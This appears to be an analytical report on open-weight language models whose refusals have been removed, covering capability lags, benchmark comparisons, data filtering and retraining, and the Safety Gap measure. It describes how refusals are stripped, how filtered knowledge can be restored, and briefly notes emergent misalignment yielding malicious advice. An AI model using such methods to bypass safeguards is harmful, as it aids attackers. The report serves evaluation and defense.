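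Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) go further in *Beyond the Binary*, arguing that developers should openly release a model only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be managed. They point out that one company may consider a model too dangerous to publish while another publishes a similar one with minimal evaluation. If models were judged only by the risk they add to what is already available, the second company's release would become the baseline, and the first company could then publish its own model and correctly report that it added almost no risk.

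Timing complicates comparisons with closed models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) treats the lag between closed and open models as preparation time. While only closed models have a new hacking ability, defenders with access can use them to find and fix weaknesses, and the companies running them can watch for misuse. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* warns that this preparation time ends when an open model catches up. Releasing an open model that only equals a six-month-old closed one therefore lets anyone have that ability with nobody watching, a danger that testers miss if they compare only the two models' scores.

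### Ten small steps

A baseline that includes every earlier release moves upward as models improve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a certain kind of attacker has a 5% chance of success using the best model available. A rule allows any release that raises this chance by no more than two percentage points. Ten developers then publish models one after another, and each model raises the chance by one point. After $n$ releases the chance, in percent, is

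$$p_n = 5 + n$$

Every release passes, because each raises the chance of success by one percentage point over the previous release. After the tenth, the chance has risen from 5% to 15%, so 150 of 1,000 such attackers would succeed, up from 50 at the start.

A real assessor might not even notice the steps. If test scores were as uncertain as some of OpenAI's, the assessor couldn't tell a one-point gain from no gain, and each developer could honestly report that its model was "within noise" of the last one.

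Something like this has already happened with general ability. The research institute Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A Qwen3 model from July 2025 scores 145.8 on it. DeepSeek-V3.2, from December, scores 146.5; Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scores 148.2; and GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6, both from April, score 149.9 and 151.6. No step in that series is as large as two points, and the uncertainty in each score is larger than the step. In nine months the total gain was nearly six points. (The index doesn't measure danger, so this illustrates the pattern and not a rise in harm.)

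One remedy is to make all ten developers compare their models with the original 5%. The third release would then fail because it would bring the total gain to three points. Another is to cap the absolute chance at, say, 10%, which would stop the sixth. Under either remedy, the developer who is stopped can correctly object that its model adds one point, just as the earlier models did, and that stopping it won't bring the chance back down to 5%. Stopping that developer achieves even less if a competitor in another country publishes anyway.

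These objections are fair for the single developer, but the ten points of added risk remain. An assessor can at least report both the gain over the best model now available and the gain since a fixed date. The same applies to edited copies, because if Zhao and Dong keep extending their Jinx series, each new copy will look unremarkable beside the one before.

### How far open models trail in 2026

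The claim that an edited open-weight model can't be very dangerous often relies on open models being weak compared with the best closed ones, but the gap between them has changed. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 Epoch AI estimate that open models lagged by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. In a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) put the lag at less than a year and said it had shortened.

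Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model was an average of four months behind the leading model between January and late May 2026. For each day, its researchers took the best open-weight model and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. Because this method favors the open model, they also tried requiring its estimated score to be strictly higher, and the lag grew to six months. The real lag may be even longer. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers aim more at the public ones, and closed companies don't always release their best models. Between January and late May, the gap in ability averaged eight points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

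More direct tests exist for hacking. In July 2026, AISI reported that the best open-weight models performed like closed models from four to seven months earlier, compared with a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. It got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on a simulated corporate network where an attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The simulation had no active defenders, and AISI regards it as weaker evidence than the short tasks.

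Other government tests gave fairly similar results. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also found GLM-5.2 about as good as Opus 4.6 at hacking, and about as good overall as GPT-5.2, which dates from December 2025. Whether the lag is still shrinking is less clear. Epoch AI found that open models lagged by an average of three months in general ability from 2023 to October 2025, slightly less than its more recent figure of four months. Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models* puts the lag in hacking at six to seven months as of October 2026, when GLM-5.3 was the best open model.

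Even if open models stay a fixed time behind closed ones, they become more capable, because closed models are improving quickly. In 2025, OpenAI could say that the worst-case version of gpt-oss mostly stayed below o3. On Epoch AI's index, o3 scores 147.3 and gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8, but Kimi K2.6 reached 151.6 in April 2026. The best open models have therefore probably passed o3 in general ability. This doesn't establish that they have passed it in biology, and AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other fields. But OpenAI was treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology in July 2025. If open models trailed by seven months in biology too, they would have matched it in February 2026.

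Kapoor's low estimate for software vulnerabilities also needs revisiting. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for six releases and at roughly $1,000 each. Researchers did this, not criminals, and a published fix shows where the flaw is. Still, the 2024 estimate relied partly on a lack of evidence of malicious success and on defenders staying ahead. A cheap way to attack users while they wait for an update weakens the assumption about defenders.

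With these newer parents, the comparison that makes an edited copy look dangerous can also change. For gpt-oss in biology, it was the comparison with the parent. For GLM-5.2 in hacking, that comparison would probably make an edited copy look harmless, because the edit would have few refusals to remove. CAISI found that the unedited model's safeguards already allow help with developing attacks. AISI's testers likewise met few obstacles. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of their tasks, but asking again a few times was enough.

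An edited model looks more worrying when compared with a closed model of equal skill, because the closed model's owner can monitor customers and close accounts. The two also differ in price. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, tasks that both models solved reliably cost $12.50 each with the closed Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. Test scores don't show this difference, which an attacker who needs hundreds of attempts would notice.

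Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, also looks weak or strong depending on the comparison. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the most recent closed models at hacking. The Decoder reports that in the same tests it beat GLM-5.2 and set a new high for open-weight models, and that its safeguards did not block the development or use of attacks. Someone publishing an edited copy of Kimi K3 could call it weak compared with closed models, but a defender whose attackers had been relying on GLM-5.2 would have reason to disagree, because those attackers could switch to a stronger model.

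## Testing whether the edit changed knowledge, skill or other behaviour

The no-new-knowledge argument holds only if the edit did not change the model's knowledge or skills. This is easier to check than most claims about danger, because anyone who can run both models can give them the same tests.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, gives the assumption some support. It cites an argument that safety training often adds a "wrapper" that suppresses a model's abilities without removing them. But real edits vary in quality, and some change more than the model's refusals.

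### A before-and-after comparison

The tester gives the parent and the edited model the same questions and compares their scores. Everything else has to stay the same, including the instructions, the software, the numerical precision of the weights, the time allowed for reasoning, the number of attempts and the marking method. Otherwise, something other than the edit may have caused a difference in scores.

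Differences in how two models are set up can be mistaken for effects of the edit. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) describes two cases from the author's own research. Abliteration is a popular kind of edit that changes the weights directly, without training the model on new examples. In a pilot study, Fafuła compared a parent model and an edited copy that had been compressed with different tools, and the edit seemed to have removed the model's doubts. Part of this finding reversed when he repeated the work with uncompressed models. The pilot models were also more erratic, giving conflicting answers across five runs of the same question 45% of the time, compared with 5% to 9% for the uncompressed models. Later he found that one edited model came with an outdated template, the file that lays out the conversation for the model, and that this template had garbled the instructions.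 He discarded those results and ran the model again with the parent's template.

Chance matters as well. If a model gets a proportion $p$ of $n$ questions right, the standard error of its score is roughly

$$\mathrm{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error is about two percentage points for a score of 70% on 448 questions, and five for a score of 80% on 64 questions. A fall of three points on the shorter test is therefore little evidence of a real change. A tester can measure the difference more precisely by comparing the two models question by question, since both answer the same easy and hard questions.

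### The Jinx scores

Zhao and Dong ran a comparison of this kind on all ten of their Jinx models. Besides the 100 harmful prompts, they used three tests of ability. IFEval has about 500 instructions that a program can check, such as writing more than 400 words. GPQA, the graduate-level science test, has 448 questions in the version they used, and LiveMathBench has 64 mathematics problems. Each cell below gives the parent's result and then the edited model's, in percent:

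| Parent model | Harmful prompts refused | IFEval | GPQA | LiveMathBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85 → 0 | 71.9 → 70.1 | 75.5 → 76.3 | 93.1 → 84.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 96 → 0 | 74.6 → 76.0 | 76.5 → 71.8 | 94.2 → 93.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 89 → 0 | 70.9 → 70.0 | 66.9 → 62.6 | 87.1 → 80.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 94 → 0 | 73.5 → 69.8 | 66.6 → 67.2 | 91.4 → 87.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99 → 2 | 78.1 → 65.6 | 70.9 → 68.6 | 76.2 → 79.7 |
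| Qwen3-14B | 86 → 0 | 73.2 → 69.9 | 60.3 → 59.1 | 81.6 → 81.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84 → 0 | 71.1 → 68.6 | 57.6 → 51.5 | 75.0 → 63.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 87 → 1 | 70.8 → 65.5 | 52.1 → 49.1 | 74.6 → 61.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 65 → 1 | 61.0 → 54.2 | 35.3 → 31.4 | 72.3 → 24.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 44 → 3 | 52.7 → 42.9 | 27.6 → 28.9 | 30.5 → 13.7 |

No edited model refused more than 3% of the harmful prompts. Zhao and Dong describe the loss of general ability as minor, which is fair for most of the larger models. On mathematics, the six models with 14 billion weights or more lost an average of about three points, while the four smaller ones lost about 22. Much of the smaller models' average loss comes from Qwen3-1.7B, which fell 48 points, though its score before the edit looks oddly high for its size. The other three small models still lost an average of about 14 points.

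GPQA shows no such pattern. The larger models lost an average of about two points and the smaller ones about three, and three of the ten edited models scored slightly higher than their parents. Qwen3-0.6B's score had almost no room to fall, because its parent scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Zhao and Dong report no margins of error, and many of the differences on GPQA are small enough to be due to chance.

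The clearest exception among the larger models is gpt-oss-20b, whose edited copy scored 12.5 points lower than its parent on IFEval, failing some 60 more instructions. The edited copy's download page on Hugging Face nevertheless describes its reasoning and instruction following as "comparable to base models". Part of the drop may come from differences in testing. Zhao and Dong ran the edited copy on different software because the usual software didn't support it, and gave it one attempt at each question instead of four.

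For the larger models, these scores support the claim that the edit changed general ability very little. The claim is false for the smallest models, but that still helps the defenders' case, because a model that has become worse at reasoning and following instructions is usually less useful to a criminal too.

### Hazardous knowledge needs its own test

A good score on GPQA doesn't show what a model knows about pathogens or explosives. The edit also targets how the model handles dangerous subjects, so any side effects may well be larger there than in mathematics. The tester therefore needs questions on the dangerous subject itself, but the parent model's refusals make its knowledge of that subject harder to measure.

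Suppose a parent model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions about biological threats but refuses to answer any of them. If refusals earn no credit, it scores zero, as happened to gpt-oss on the Gryphon test. An edited model that knows the same 60 answers and gives them scores 60, even though the edit taught it no new answers. This scoring can also hide damage. If the edit destroyed a quarter of the knowledge, the edited model would score 45 and still look far more knowledgeable than its parent.

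One way round this is to measure knowledge without asking for a reply. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so a tester can feed it a question followed by each candidate answer and see which answer it finds most likely. Long answers would be at a disadvantage if the tester simply multiplied the probabilities, so a typical score averages over the answer's length. For an answer $a$ of $k$ tokens to a question $q$, it is

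$$s(a) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log p(a_i \mid q, a_1, \ldots, a_{i-1})$$

The answer with the highest $s$ counts as the model's choice. The model never writes anything, so it has no opportunity to refuse.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used a method of this sort with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons, written to be harmless enough to publish. The team found that always picking the longest of the four options gave the right answer 46% of the time. They therefore used 1,076 questions on which the model had to rate each answer without seeing the others. For ordinary multiple-choice testing, they kept only 868 questions, dropping those that three other models could guess from the options alone.

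These scores are limited because refusal training could shift the probabilities as well as the replies, and because a model that recognizes a correct fact may be unable to explain a procedure. A tester can add harmless questions that draw on the same knowledge and that the parent will usually answer, such as how to fix a failed laboratory culture. If the parent and the edited model do equally well on these questions and on the probability test, the parent's zero on the open questions probably came from its refusals.

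### When the model never learned it

Removing refusals from a model exposes much less if it never learned about dangerous pathogens. Nobody can tell whether it did from the original model's refusals, because a refusal looks the same whether or not the model knows the answer.

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a developer can deliberately produce such ignorance by removing dangerous text from the training data. They trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. One model was trained on unfiltered text. For the others, a program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a blocklist, which another model had compiled from 24,453 documents about biological threats. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, which was about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A less strict version sent the flagged documents in the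 last stage to a second program, which kept those it classified as harmless. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, including 53 subjects outside the filtered areas of biology. But they did no better than guessing on the WMDP-Bio questions when they had to rate each answer separately. General benchmarks alone would not have revealed this difference in knowledge.

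None of these models had instruction training, so they had no refusals to remove. Applying their results to edited models is therefore an inference, but a fairly safe one. If a developer turned a filtered model into a chatbot that refuses questions about biological weapons, and somebody then removed the refusals, the copy would answer readily, but many of its answers would be wrong.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, came close to showing this, using medicine as a harmless stand-in. They trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights, leaving out individual medical words and phrases instead of whole documents. After further training as a chatbot, the largest filtered model still replied to medical questions, but its answers were about ten times less correct than those of an unfiltered model and four times less relevant and coherent. It scored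 near chance on multiple-choice medical exams, while its results in other subjects, including biology, barely changed.

Filtering also worked better as models grew. At the largest size, the filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. This figure measures how little the model learned, not how much computing it would take to teach it medicine afterwards. Leaving out whole documents instead gave a fraction of about 1/30. Rathi and Radford also trained their models to refuse medical questions, and the filtered ones learned this better than an unfiltered one. So a developer can train a model that both lacks the knowledge and refuses questions about it, and an edit would remove only the refusals.

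All these models are small by current standards. The result also depends on how much text the developer removes. OpenAI's lighter filtering of biology data for gpt-oss seems to have achieved little. Filtering is much less useful against harms that need no rare facts. O'Brien and colleagues tested another group's models, trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content, and found that they did not consistently resist harmful retraining better than unfiltered models. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small part of the training text, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. If that is right, removing the refusals from a model trained on filtered biology data would expose little knowledge about pathogens, but would still expose the model's full ability to help a blackmailer.

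### Putting the knowledge back

Knowledge kept out of a model by filtering its pretraining data is much harder to restore than knowledge removed after pretraining. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), attackers can use a few hundred steps of further training, which take negligible compute, to restore an ability removed after pretraining. Undoing filtering in language models takes orders of magnitude more compute.

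O'Brien's team tested both filtering and removal after pretraining on their own models. Their example of removal was circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of dangerous material. On ordinary tests, circuit breaking did about as well as filtering. But it quickly stopped working when they trained the model further, even on harmless text from Wikipedia. The same training did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

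This creates a problem for the no-new-knowledge argument. Suppose a developer has used something like circuit breaking on a parent model, and a hobbyist who removes its refusals through further training may unintentionally restore the scrambled knowledge. The edited model would then do better than its parent on a test of hazardous knowledge, even if nobody had taught it anything about the subject and the test left no room for refusals. Whether the edit "added knowledge" would be a matter of definition, but the edited model could answer questions that its parent couldn't.

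Filtering can also be undone, with more work. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on up to 305 million tokens of text about biological threats, in 10,000 steps, which took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. The filtered models largely resisted this training, lasting more than ten times as long as earlier defenses. But the researchers point out that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, and that someone able to run 100 steps can usually run thousands. They expect good training material to be harder to get than computing power. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and they contain only harmless stand-ins for dangerous information.

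*DETER* (2026) describes an attempt to make this retraining even harder. During pretraining, the researchers add a signal that pushes the model away from learning medical text, again as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In a model of 113 million weights, this made medical knowledge harder to restore, and combining it with filtering gave a better trade-off between resistance and general ability. The signal also weakened the model's knowledge of biology. Aiming it only at medical words reduced this damage but made the model easier to retrain. The largest model they tested had about a billion weights, and they don't claim that the results carry over to bigger models or to dangerous knowledge.

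An attacker may not need to retrain the model, because a model can use text it is given. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when they were given the relevant summary. Circuit breaking helped defend against this because it disrupted the models' use of dangerous text as well as their memory of it. But when the researchers both retrained the models and gave them the summaries, every combination of defenses failed.

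O'Brien and colleagues note that if a model can find the text with a search tool, a person can too, so the model may not add much. That argument is reasonable for simple facts but weaker for someone who can find a technical paper but can't follow it. Their test doesn't cover that case, because they chose questions that a nonexpert could easily answer using the summary. Evaluators should therefore test an edited model made from a filtered parent both with and without a web browser.

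### Twenty-one thousand stock forecasts

A model can keep its knowledge and skills and still behave differently. Fafuła looked for such changes in a task unrelated to refusing. He used two parent models, Google's Gemma-4-26B and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, and a popular copy of each that the publisher huihui-ai had edited by abliteration.

Each model played the research director of an investment fund. It read a set of analysts' notes and the transcript of a debate about a company listed in Warsaw, then predicted whether the shares would rise or fall over the coming week. It also stated how confident it was and wrote one sentence arguing against its own decision. All four models read identical material. With 60 companies, 18 weeks, five attempts at each forecast and four models, this came to

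$$60 \times 18 \times 5 \times 4 = 21{,}600$$

forecasts. Weekly share prices are close to a coin flip, so skill could hardly explain a steady difference between a parent and its copy. The parents refused none of their 10,800 forecasts, so the edit had no refusals to remove here.

Fafuła found these differences between each edited model and its parent:

| What changed after the edit | Gemma | Qwen |
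|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of a rise | 12.2 percentage points more | 7.4 percentage points more |
| Length of the self-criticism | 4.0 words longer | 7.4 words longer |
| Words of doubt per 100 words of self-criticism | 0.95 fewer | 2.17 fewer |
| Stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.008 lower | 0.109 higher |

Both edited models were more optimistic, criticized themselves at greater length, and used fewer words expressing doubt and more concessions, such as "although". Optimism is the best supported of these effects because Fafuła publicly predicted it before collecting the data. He had not predicted the other two in this form, and he settled his list of doubt words only after the run.

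The market's rise of about 15% over the period can't explain the gap, since parent and copy were given the same evidence. The edited models were also more optimistic in weeks when the market fell, by 9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen. The edit didn't simply break the models, either. Every forecast was in the correct format, and the two Qwen models did equally well on the other checks of instruction-following. The edited Gemma was somewhat vaguer about what would change its forecast, with 85% of its answers naming a specific price or level, down from 95%.

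Stated confidence moved in opposite directions in the two models, although the same publisher had edited both. The change for Gemma was tiny but larger than chance would explain. A tester therefore can't assume that a side effect seen in one family of models will appear in another, or that it will go in the same direction if it does.

Other models lean towards optimism without any edit. *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026) found that GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5 and GLM-5.3 each predicted gains on about 70% of tasks, but only 51% of the stocks rose. These figures aren't comparable with Fafuła's because the tasks were different, but the edits he tested may have strengthened a bias that language models already have.

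Fafuła's conclusion that an edited model is "a different decision-maker" goes a little beyond his evidence. His draft study covers one publisher's edits, one task, one role and one language, Polish. He acknowledges that the models might behave differently outside the role, and that the optimism may reflect a general tendency to be positive or agreeable. A more agreeable model could be more dangerous because it might encourage someone with a violent plan, as Samuel Hunter fears. But forecasting Polish shares is too different from such a conversation to be evidence of how a model would behave in it.

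### Truthfulness and emergent misalignment

There is some evidence that abliteration makes models less truthful. TruthfulQA tests models on questions that have a popular but wrong answer, such as whether juice fasts detoxify the body. In an informal comparison, an edited copy of Qwen3.5-27B, also made by huihui-ai, chose the correct answer 34.5% of the time, compared with 40.3% for its parent. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the copy scored 83.8% and its parent 84.4%. So the edit hardly affected general knowledge but made the model more likely to pick popular falsehoods. Other models had shown the same pattern in 2024.

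It isn't clear why. Some of the questions may be close to subjects that the parent handles cautiously, or the edit may have made the model more likely to agree with common beliefs. huihui-ai describes its method as crude, so a more careful edit might do less damage. But people had downloaded the crude version more than 200,000 times, and a user who asks it about medicines is more likely to be harmed by a confident mistake than by a missing refusal.

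A more alarming possibility is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task makes it behave badly in general. Fafuła compares his results with this effect, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They trained models to write insecure code without telling the user. Some of the models then expressed hostility towards people and gave malicious advice on subjects that the training examples had not mentioned.

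This evidence concerns further training on bad examples, so it doesn't directly cover abliteration, which involves no such training. Fafuła's edited models showed optimism rather than malice. The evidence also doesn't apply equally to every edit made by training, because answering harmful requests is different from volunteering harmful advice to people who wanted something else. Betley and colleagues found that models trained to accept harmful requests behaved differently from those trained on insecure code.

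The risk is more plausible for edits that train a model on many harmful replies, or that combine removing refusals with training in a new skill such as hacking. Zhao and Dong made the Jinx models through further training, but their tests covered only refusals, instruction following, science and mathematics, and would not reveal such a change. A tester can look for one by asking the parent and the edited model ordinary questions about money, health or family quarrels and comparing the advice.

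## Measuring capability and willingness to answer together

A model is little use to an attacker if it gets every question about pathogens wrong, or if it knows the answers but always declines. Testers therefore need to count refusals as well as compare knowledge scores from before and after the refusals are removed. In July 2025 FAR.AI, a research organization, released software that combines the two measures.

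*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) calls the combination of capability and willingness to answer *effective dangerous capability*, meaning a model's capacity to give accurate, usable instructions when somebody asks for something harmful. The *safety gap* is the difference in that capacity between a model as its developer released it and the same model with its refusals removed.

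### Accuracy times compliance

The direct way to measure this would be to ask realistic dangerous questions and have experts mark the replies. Dombrowski and colleagues know of no public benchmark that does so, and publishing one with the right answers attached would be a risk in itself. They measure two simpler things and multiply them:

$$E = k \times c$$

Here $k$ is the share of questions the model gets right on a test of hazardous knowledge, and $c$ is its *compliance rate*, the share of harmful requests it answers. $E$ is a rough estimate of $a_g$, the term in the earlier sum for the chance that someone who asks for harmful help gets a useful answer.

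For $k$ they use the full WMDP test, which has nearly 4,000 questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Models rarely refuse these questions, but in case one does, FAR.AI's software compares how likely the model is to begin its reply with A, B, C or D, and takes the most likely letter as the answer. O'Brien's team instead scored each full answer separately. FAR.AI's method is quicker, but its prompt shows all four options together, so the model can pick up clues from their wording.

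To measure $c$, the team created 283 open-ended requests about biological weapons, 312 about chemical weapons and 516 about cyber attacks. A language model wrote them from a list of topics, and a second model removed any it classified as safe. Older sets of harmful requests deal mostly with common crimes, and a model's compliance with those can be a poor guide to its compliance with requests about weapons and cyber attacks. Alibaba's report on Qwen-2.5 showed low compliance on crime, fraud, pornography and privacy, yet the 7-billion-parameter version answered 43% of FAR.AI's biology requests.

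A third language model then grades each reply as compliance or refusal using StrongREJECT, a published method that agrees well with human judgments of harmfulness. The requests have no answer key, so the grader may count a confident but wrong reply as compliance. The compliance results therefore have to be read alongside the accuracy figure.

The capability and willingness scores come from different questions, which is a weakness. FAR.AI's *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* linked the two more closely in its chemistry case study. It took WMDP chemistry questions that a filter had flagged as dangerous and rewrote them as open-ended requests, so both scores covered much the same facts.

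### One edited model, two possible parents

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a parent model gets 70% of the knowledge questions right and answers 10% of harmful requests. Its edited copy gets 68% right and answers 95%. Then

$$E_{\text{parent}} = 0.70 \times 0.10 = 0.07 \qquad E_{\text{edited}} = 0.68 \times 0.95 \approx 0.65$$

The edited model scores slightly lower than the original on knowledge tests but gives about nine times as much usable help. Reporting only the knowledge scores would accurately show the small decline but miss the increase in help.

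If the parent already answered 60% of harmful requests, it would score 0.42, and the same edited copy would still score 0.65. The safety gap would shrink from 0.58 to 0.23, and the edit would raise the score by only about half. The gap is smaller because this second parent refused fewer harmful requests, so the edit had fewer refusals to remove.

If an edit leaves knowledge unchanged at $k$, the gap is simply

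$$k \times (c_{\text{edited}} - c_{\text{parent}})$$

The gap in scores between a model with its refusals removed and its parent can be small because neither can give much harmful help, or because the parent would have answered anyway. In both cases the modified copy is hardly more dangerous than its parent. But in the second case the parent was already dangerous, so a tester should always report both scores along with the gap.

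### Results for Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5

Dombrowski and colleagues tested two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama-3 and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5. The table shows the products calculated from their biology results. The last number in each model's name is its size in billions of weights.

| Parent model | Accuracy, parent → edited | Compliance, parent → edited | Effective dangerous capability | Safety gap |
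|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 57% → 56% | 2% → 67% | 0.01 → 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 66% → 66% | 3% → 85% | 0.02 → 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73% → 74% | 0% → 98% | 0.00 → 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 83% → 82% | 39% → 100% | 0.32 → 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82% → 82% | 18% → 99% | 0.15 → 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.1-405B* | 85% → 85% | 3% → 80% | 0.03 → 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B* | 51% → 45% | 74% → 51% | 0.38 → 0.23 | −0.15 |
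| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 67% → 65% | 75% → 92% | 0.50 → 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75% → 74% | 43% → 99% | 0.32 → 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 81% → 81% | 20% → 100% | 0.16 → 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 84% → 84% | 21% → 98% | 0.18 → 0.82 | 0.65 |

The edited copies are abliterated, except in the two rows with an asterisk. The team could not make a good abliterated copy at those sizes, so it edited those models by further training instead.

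Apart from the smallest Qwen, no model's accuracy changed by more than two points when its refusals were removed. This strongly supports defenders of edited models, but their argument fails once compliance is measured too. Llama-3.1-8B answered at most one of the 283 biology requests, and its edited copy answered nearly all of them.

The models scored lower in chemistry and hacking because they knew less about those subjects, but the pattern was similar. The edited Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.53 in chemistry and 0.45 in hacking, while its parent model scored about 0.01 or less in each.

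Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the safety gap widens as models grow. That is broadly true of both families, for somewhat different reasons. The small Llama parents refuse nearly everything, so the gap grows because larger copies know more and answer more often. But it doesn't grow at every step. The two 70B parents are leaky, and their gaps are smaller than the 8B model's. (The paper's charts omit Llama-3.1-70B on the grounds that it overlaps with Llama-3.3-70B, although its parent answered twice as many biology requests.)

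The 405B row isn't strictly comparable with the other Llama rows because that model was edited in a different way. Dombrowski and colleagues also made copies of the smaller models by further training. With those copies, the gaps from 1B to 405B are 0.32, 0.45, 0.53, 0.49 and 0.65, using Llama-3.3 for the 70B size. The copies' own scores rise at every step, from 0.33 to 0.68, so the firmer finding is that larger models are more dangerous once they stop refusing.

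In the Qwen family, the gap between the parent and its edited copy grows by 0.55 from 1.5B to 72B. About 0.33 of that comes from the larger parent refusing more, and 0.22 from the larger copy being more capable. The 0.5B parent already answered 74% of the requests, and the edit made it less accurate and less compliant, so at that size the edited model is no more dangerous than its parent.

A copy can also lose its refusals by accident. After further training on harmless replies, Llama-3.1-8B answered up to 86% of the biology requests. Testers should therefore measure compliance even in copies not advertised as uncensored.

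The product leaves out how well a model writes. On 100 trivia questions, a grading model typically rated answers from the copies edited by further training 10 to 30 points lower than their parents' answers. The Llama-3.1-8B copy scored 70%, compared with 93% for its parent, but its WMDP accuracy in biology did not change, so its score for effective dangerous capability is probably too high. Abliterated copies wrote about as well as their parents.

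### Correcting for guesses

A model that knows no biology still gets about a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing. If it also answers every harmful request, it scores 0.25, even though its help is worthless. To correct for this, suppose that the model knows a share $s$ of the answers and guesses the rest. Its accuracy is then $k = s + (1-s)/4$, which gives

$$s = \frac{k - 0.25}{0.75}$$

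In the invented example, the parent's 70% becomes 60%, and the copy's 68% becomes about 57%. The parent's score falls from 0.07 to 0.06 and the copy's from 0.65 to 0.54, so the copy still gives about nine times as much help.

The correction matters more for weak models. The abliterated Llama-3.2-1B got 36% of the hacking questions right and answered 71% of the hacking requests, and the correction lowers its score from 0.26 to 0.10. The score of the abliterated Llama-3.3-70B drops much less in proportion, from 0.58 to 0.44. The larger model looks a little over twice as dangerous as the smaller one without the correction, and about four times as dangerous with it.

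The 25% floor for guessing may be too low. A model that always chose the longest option would score 46% in biology and get credit for knowing 28% of the answers. Qwen2.5-0.5B's score of 51% is not far above 46%, so its parent's 0.38 may reflect very little knowledge of biology.

### Which requests the model answers

Multiplying accuracy by compliance assumes that a model is as willing to answer hard requests as easy ones. In another invented case, a parent model receives 50 easy requests and 50 hard ones. It could correctly answer 90% of the easy requests and 30% of the hard ones, so its accuracy is 60%. If it refuses half of each group, users get 30 correct answers, which matches the product. If it answers only the easy requests, they get 45, and if it answers only the hard ones, they get 15.

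The parent in this example has an accuracy of 60% and a compliance rate of 50% throughout, so those two figures can't reveal which case applies. They only set limits. The share of requests that get a correct answer must lie between

$$\max(0,\; k + c - 1) \quad \text{and} \quad \min(k,\; c)$$

For the edited copy with 68% accuracy and 95% compliance, this range is 0.63 to 0.68, so the assumption barely matters. For the leaky parent with 70% accuracy and 60% compliance, it is 0.30 to 0.60, so the gap between the two models could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.38. The measure is therefore weakest for leaky parents, where the comparison is closest. Marking every reply for correctness as well as willingness would remove the problem, but the tester would need experts and a secure place to keep the answers.

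Even these limits depend on the WMDP score being a fair measure of how often the model could answer a dangerous request correctly. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their measure overstates the danger if models are worse at dangerous questions than at the harmless ones in WMDP. Picking the right answer from four options is also much easier than helping someone through a task that keeps going wrong.

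WMDP scores are also approaching the maximum. Llama-3.1-405B, a model from 2024, already answered 85% of the biology questions correctly. If neither model refused any questions, a much more capable model from 2026 could score at most 0.15 higher than Llama, however much better its advice was.

### A benchmark of terrorist requests

Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, graded the help in each reply instead of inferring it from a separate knowledge test. In the pilot run of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, published in July 2026, it tested 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed, from developers including Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba and Mistral. Two of the 27 were edited models that other people had made and shared.

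The pilot described in Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) used almost 2,500 English prompts based on real terrorist activity, covering 26 of the roughly 150 kinds of misuse that the organization had listed. Each prompt was a single question with no follow-up, no jailbreak and no second attempt after a refusal. The testers varied whether the person asking admitted wanting to cause harm, gave no harmful purpose or claimed to be a researcher.

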